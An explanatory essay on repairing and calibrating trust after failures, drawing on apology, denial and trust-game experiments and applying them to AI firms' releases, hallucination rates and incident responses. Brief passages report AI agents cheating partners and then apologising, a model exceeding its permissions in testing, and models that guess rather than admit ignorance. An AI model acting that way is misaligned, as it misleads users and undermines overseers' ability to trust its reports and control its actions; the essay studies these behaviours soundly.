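Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to play a manager who was hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter said the candidate's last firm had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. Depending on the version, she was accused of doing it on purpose or because she didn't know the tax rules well enough. She then either admitted it, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office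 politics.

An apology generally worked better than a denial when the job candidate was accused of incompetence. When she was accused of dishonesty, students who heard a denial rated her integrity higher, and were more willing to hire her and give her responsibility, than those who heard an apology. The pattern did not appear on two of the five measures, one of which was how competent students thought she was.

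Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to what a single act reveals about a person. One excellent performance proves that someone has the skill, so a person who admits a blunder can still show competence later. But a theft shows that someone is dishonest, and later honesty does not disprove it, because dishonest people also behave well when it suits them.

Neither reply fully repaired the damage. In ratings by a separate group of 71 students, trust rose after the reply but generally stayed below its level before the accusation.

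In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling from the state accountancy board, which had ordered an independent audit. A ruling of innocence raised trust on all five measures. Trust was generally lower when the ruling contradicted what the candidate had said. But if the board found her guilty of deliberate misconduct, she did about as well on most measures after a false denial as after a confession. The researchers call this irrational and suggest that managers should reward honesty more.

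Fuoli notes in *Denial outperforms apology* that crisis-communication specialists generally recommend that companies apologise. However, experiments on trust between people have consistently found that denial works better than apology against a charge of deliberate abuse. The students in these experiments were judging a stranger on video, and customers who have dealt with a company for years may react differently.

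The tax return was the same in both versions of the story, and only the motive differed. A firm therefore gains if the public sees its failure as a mistake. People could have seen OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal that way, but the company kept quiet about it for four weeks, which gave them a reason to question its honesty as well.

### Lasting damage from deception

In *Promises and lies* (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow studied how trust recovers. In their experiment, 262 students played seven rounds of a game with what they thought was another student. In each round the player could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back.

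The researchers scripted the partner to give back nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Half the players also received a false promise of $12 before each of the first two rounds. Before the third round, some players received a promise of $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some neither.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much each factor changed the share of players who passed the money on. The long-run figures are estimates from the researchers' model.

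| Factor | Compared with | Round 3 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, no earlier lies | No message | +58 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology, no earlier lies | No message | +6 | +2 | +2 |
| Earlier lies, no later message | No lies, no message | 0 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise after earlier lies | Lies, no later message | +7 | +10 | +8 |

Differences of 10 points or less could be chance. Players who had lost money without being lied to trusted the partner again after several fair rounds, even if the partner had said nothing, though a promise restored their trust sooner. Players who had been lied to never fully trusted the partner again, and a promise did little to speed their recovery, presumably because the lies had been promises too. Browser makers reacted similarly to Entrust, the certificate authority that offered Mozilla much the same commitments it had already broken.

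In the first two rounds, the dishonest partner earned an average of $12.10 a round, against $8.53 for a partner who took the money without lying. In the next four rounds, the dishonest partner averaged $3.95 and the other partner $6.48. Lying gained about $7 at first and lost about $10 later, so it would have been profitable only for someone who planned to leave early.

The researchers point out that their design made trust easier to recover. Players learned what the partner would have given back even when they had kept their money, whereas a customer who has left a firm does not see it improve. The apology included no explanation and no offer to make up the loss. Recovery is harder still for an AI service, because the players could see the $9, but a user who cannot check an assistant's answers will not notice that they have become more accurate.

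### When the AI system apologises

Chatbots often apologise for their mistakes, and researchers have begun to test whether this helps. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared rote, empathic and explanatory chatbot apologies. People generally preferred the explanatory ones but disagreed about which kind suits a hallucination. The experiment did not test responses without an apology, so it cannot show whether apologising works better than only correcting the mistake.

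*When Robots Say No* (2025) reports mixed results from experiments with robots. In one, after repeated failures, no apology, denial, promise or explanation fully restored trust. In another, explanations that blamed outside factors worked best, and those that admitted a lack of integrity worked worst. AI firms therefore face the same temptation as in the interview experiment, because an excuse can restore trust even if it is false.

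An apology from an AI system is also weak evidence of what the system will do next. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), AI agents played a game in which they could cooperate or cheat, then send apologies and payments. After some rounds in which one Mistral agent cheated the other, both sent identical apologies. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini often cooperated after the cheater paid compensation, but neither payments nor kind words reliably led to better behaviour across models. The researchers recommend judging an agent's repair efforts by its later actions.

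### Trust that matches reliability

In the repair experiments, any rise in trust counts as a success, but more trust helps users only if the service deserves it. John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), call trust calibrated when it matches what a machine can do. People who trust a machine too much act on its mistakes, while those who trust it too little don't use it when it would help, like the participants in the forecasting studies who bet on their own forecasts instead of a better model's.

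Suppose a user asks an assistant 100 questions about cooking and 100 about employment law, and it gets one cooking answer and ten legal answers wrong. Checking an answer takes five minutes and catches any error, while acting on a wrong answer wastes two hours.

| What the user does | Time spent checking | Time lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 0 | 22 hours | 22 hours |
| Checks everything | 16 h 40 min | 0 | 16 h 40 min |
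| Checks only the legal answers | 8 h 20 min | 2 hours | 10 h 20 min |

The third user does best because her trust matches the assistant's reliability on each subject. If an advertising campaign persuaded her to trust the legal answers too, she would lose nearly 12 hours. The firm would probably benefit, at least until she discovered the errors, because people who don't stop to check can ask more questions. The firm's interest in raising trust therefore conflicts most with the user's interest in matching trust to reliability on questions where errors are hard to notice.

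### Choices before launch

**Staged release.** A firm can limit the harm from a fault by releasing a new feature to a few users first. Suppose 100 million people would each use a feature once a day, and a fault produces a dangerous answer once in 100,000 uses. Releasing the feature to everyone would lead to 7,000 dangerous answers in the first week, compared with 70 if the firm started with 1% of users.

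The firm also has to learn of the fault during that week, which depends on how many of the people affected notice and report it. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one report.

| How often the fault occurs | Share of cases that users report | Cases in a week, full release | Cases in a week, 1% release | Chance of a report in the 1% stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 uses | 5% | 7,000 | 70 | 97% |
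| 1 in 100,000 uses | 1% | 7,000 | 70 | 51% |
| 1 in 10 million uses | 5% | 70 | 0.7 | 3% |

Staged release works very well for faults that are common or obvious. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1% of machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the company would have seen the problem immediately. Staged release works much less well for plausible wrong answers, which few people report, and for rare disasters. In the second row, keeping the feature at 1% for four weeks would raise the chance of a report to 94% but delay wider release by a month.

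AI firms already stage some releases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gave that model to a limited set of organisations first and planned to extend it to all paying users within days. Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected users first. These early users are not a random sample. An organisation with expert staff may never ask the questions that cause trouble for ordinary users, and a few days is little time for a subtle fault to appear.

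**Keeping the feature separate.** A firm can also launch an AI feature under a separate name, or in a place that people have to choose to visit. *Measuring Image Spillovers in Umbrella-Branded Products* (Mary Sullivan, 1990) suggests that a shared name spreads damage. It found that reports of sudden acceleration in the Audi 5000 also reduced demand for other Audi models. If Google had offered AI Overviews only on a separate page, fewer people would have seen the advice to eat rocks, and those who did would have known they were using something new. But far fewer people would have used the summaries, which is presumably why Google put them at the top of the results.

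A warning label is a cheaper form of separation, but it loses its meaning if the firm leaves it on indefinitely. Gmail carried the label "beta", meaning a trial version, for more than five years.

**Showing sources.** Links raise trust in AI answers even when the links are wrong, so adding them can widen the gap between trust and reliability. Sources help when they make checking quick. If the assistant in the example showed the relevant passage beside each claim, and a check took one minute instead of five, the user could check all 200 answers in 3 hours 20 minutes and lose nothing to errors.

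**Declining to answer.** An assistant that says when it does not know helps users decide what to check. Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues tested a milder version in 2024, asking 404 people to answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search tool. When the tool began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right.

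### Does the market reward models that admit ignorance?

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this with a test of 3,000 factual questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as its wrong answers divided by all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part.

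| Model and effort setting, autumn 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum) | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 59% |

The figures for the two OpenAI models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Carbon and Opus from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

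The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of answers are wrong. A hypothetical model that knows 75% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the remaining questions gets about 15% of all questions wrong and leaves 10% unanswered. One that knows 50% and guesses on 4% of the rest gets only 2% wrong. The first model is more useful for a quiz, but the second is better whenever a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good, which is surely true of many medical and legal questions. A low rate does not require much knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

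Artificial Analysis' overall ranking gives models some credit for not guessing. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of a model's score and avoiding guesses makes up 5%. If GPT-6.2 Astra had guessed as rarely as Argon and otherwise scored the same, it would have gained almost three points, while one point separated the third-placed model from Carbon. Many other tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help, as Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

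Models that guess a lot still rank at or near the top. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first overall and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the factual questions correctly, and its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was 67. That implies it got about 12% wrong, a hallucination rate of about 57% (wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't answer correctly). In April, GPT-5.5 ranked first despite a hallucination rate of 86%, against 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, on an older version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

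Firms seem to think that buyers care about accuracy. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it advertised a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed the figure to 2% the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model's rate at 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. The two firms were measuring different things, so a buyer's idea of the model would depend heavily on which figure they saw.

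Google has had mixed rewards for making models that guess less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credited fewer hallucinations as one reason for the model's strong result, and Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) put Carbon's low hallucination rate in a headline. Yet seven weeks after Argon's launch, Google replaced it in the Gemini app with Gemini 4 Neon, as Constantin reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026). Neon may guess as rarely as Argon did, but Google was promoting it on the speed and price in that title.

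This evidence, including Ramp's figures, which undercount Google, doesn't show how buyers would choose if they could easily compare guessing rates. Many businesses also buy AI mainly to write code, which they can test, so invented facts may matter little to them. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that early feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was mostly negative, but the main complaint was that it misjudged what users wanted, which people notice at once, whereas they often miss an invented fact. So far, buyers seem to choose mainly on knowledge, speed and price, and to treat restraint about guessing as a bonus.

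### Choices after a failure

**Prompt notice.** The experiments support speaking early, but only indirectly. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found in two laboratory studies that refusing to comment is a poor response to an accusation of either dishonesty or incompetence. Like an apology, silence leaves a charge of dishonesty unanswered, and like a denial, it gives no sign that the person will improve. But people in those studies had already heard the accusation, whereas a firm hiding a failure has not yet been accused. The lasting harm that lies did to trust in Schweitzer and colleagues' game is therefore the more relevant warning. It applies only if the truth comes out, but the people harmed by the failure need prompt notice either way.

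**An independent investigation** has the best support as a way of matching trust to the facts. In Kim and colleagues' second experiment, an audit raised trust in an innocent candidate and lowered it in a guilty one, whereas apologies and denials could each raise trust in someone who did not deserve it. However, the auditor was a state board with power over the candidate's licence. The experiment did not test an investigator working on terms set by the accused, as METR did when it reviewed the incident at OpenAI, and people might reasonably give that kind of investigator's findings less weight.

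**Withdrawing the feature.** None of these experiments tested withdrawal. Withdrawing a feature stops further harm, and Apple ended the false headlines by switching off its news summaries. But players in the trust game regained their trust by watching their partner behave well, and users cannot see a withdrawn feature work well. A firm that wants the feature back would do better to repair it and release it again in stages, with results that outsiders can check.

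**Compensation.** Schweitzer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which offers to make amends helped restore cooperation, and they suggest that the apology they tested may have failed partly because it included no such offer. Compensation also costs the firm money, so it is harder to fake than regret. Deloitte, for example, gave the Australian government a partial refund, but nobody has measured whether this restored any trust.

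**Evidence of change.** After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, but customers have only the word of the firm whose conduct was in question. Gray Swan's tests, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, are better evidence, because an outside company ran them and can repeat them on each new model.
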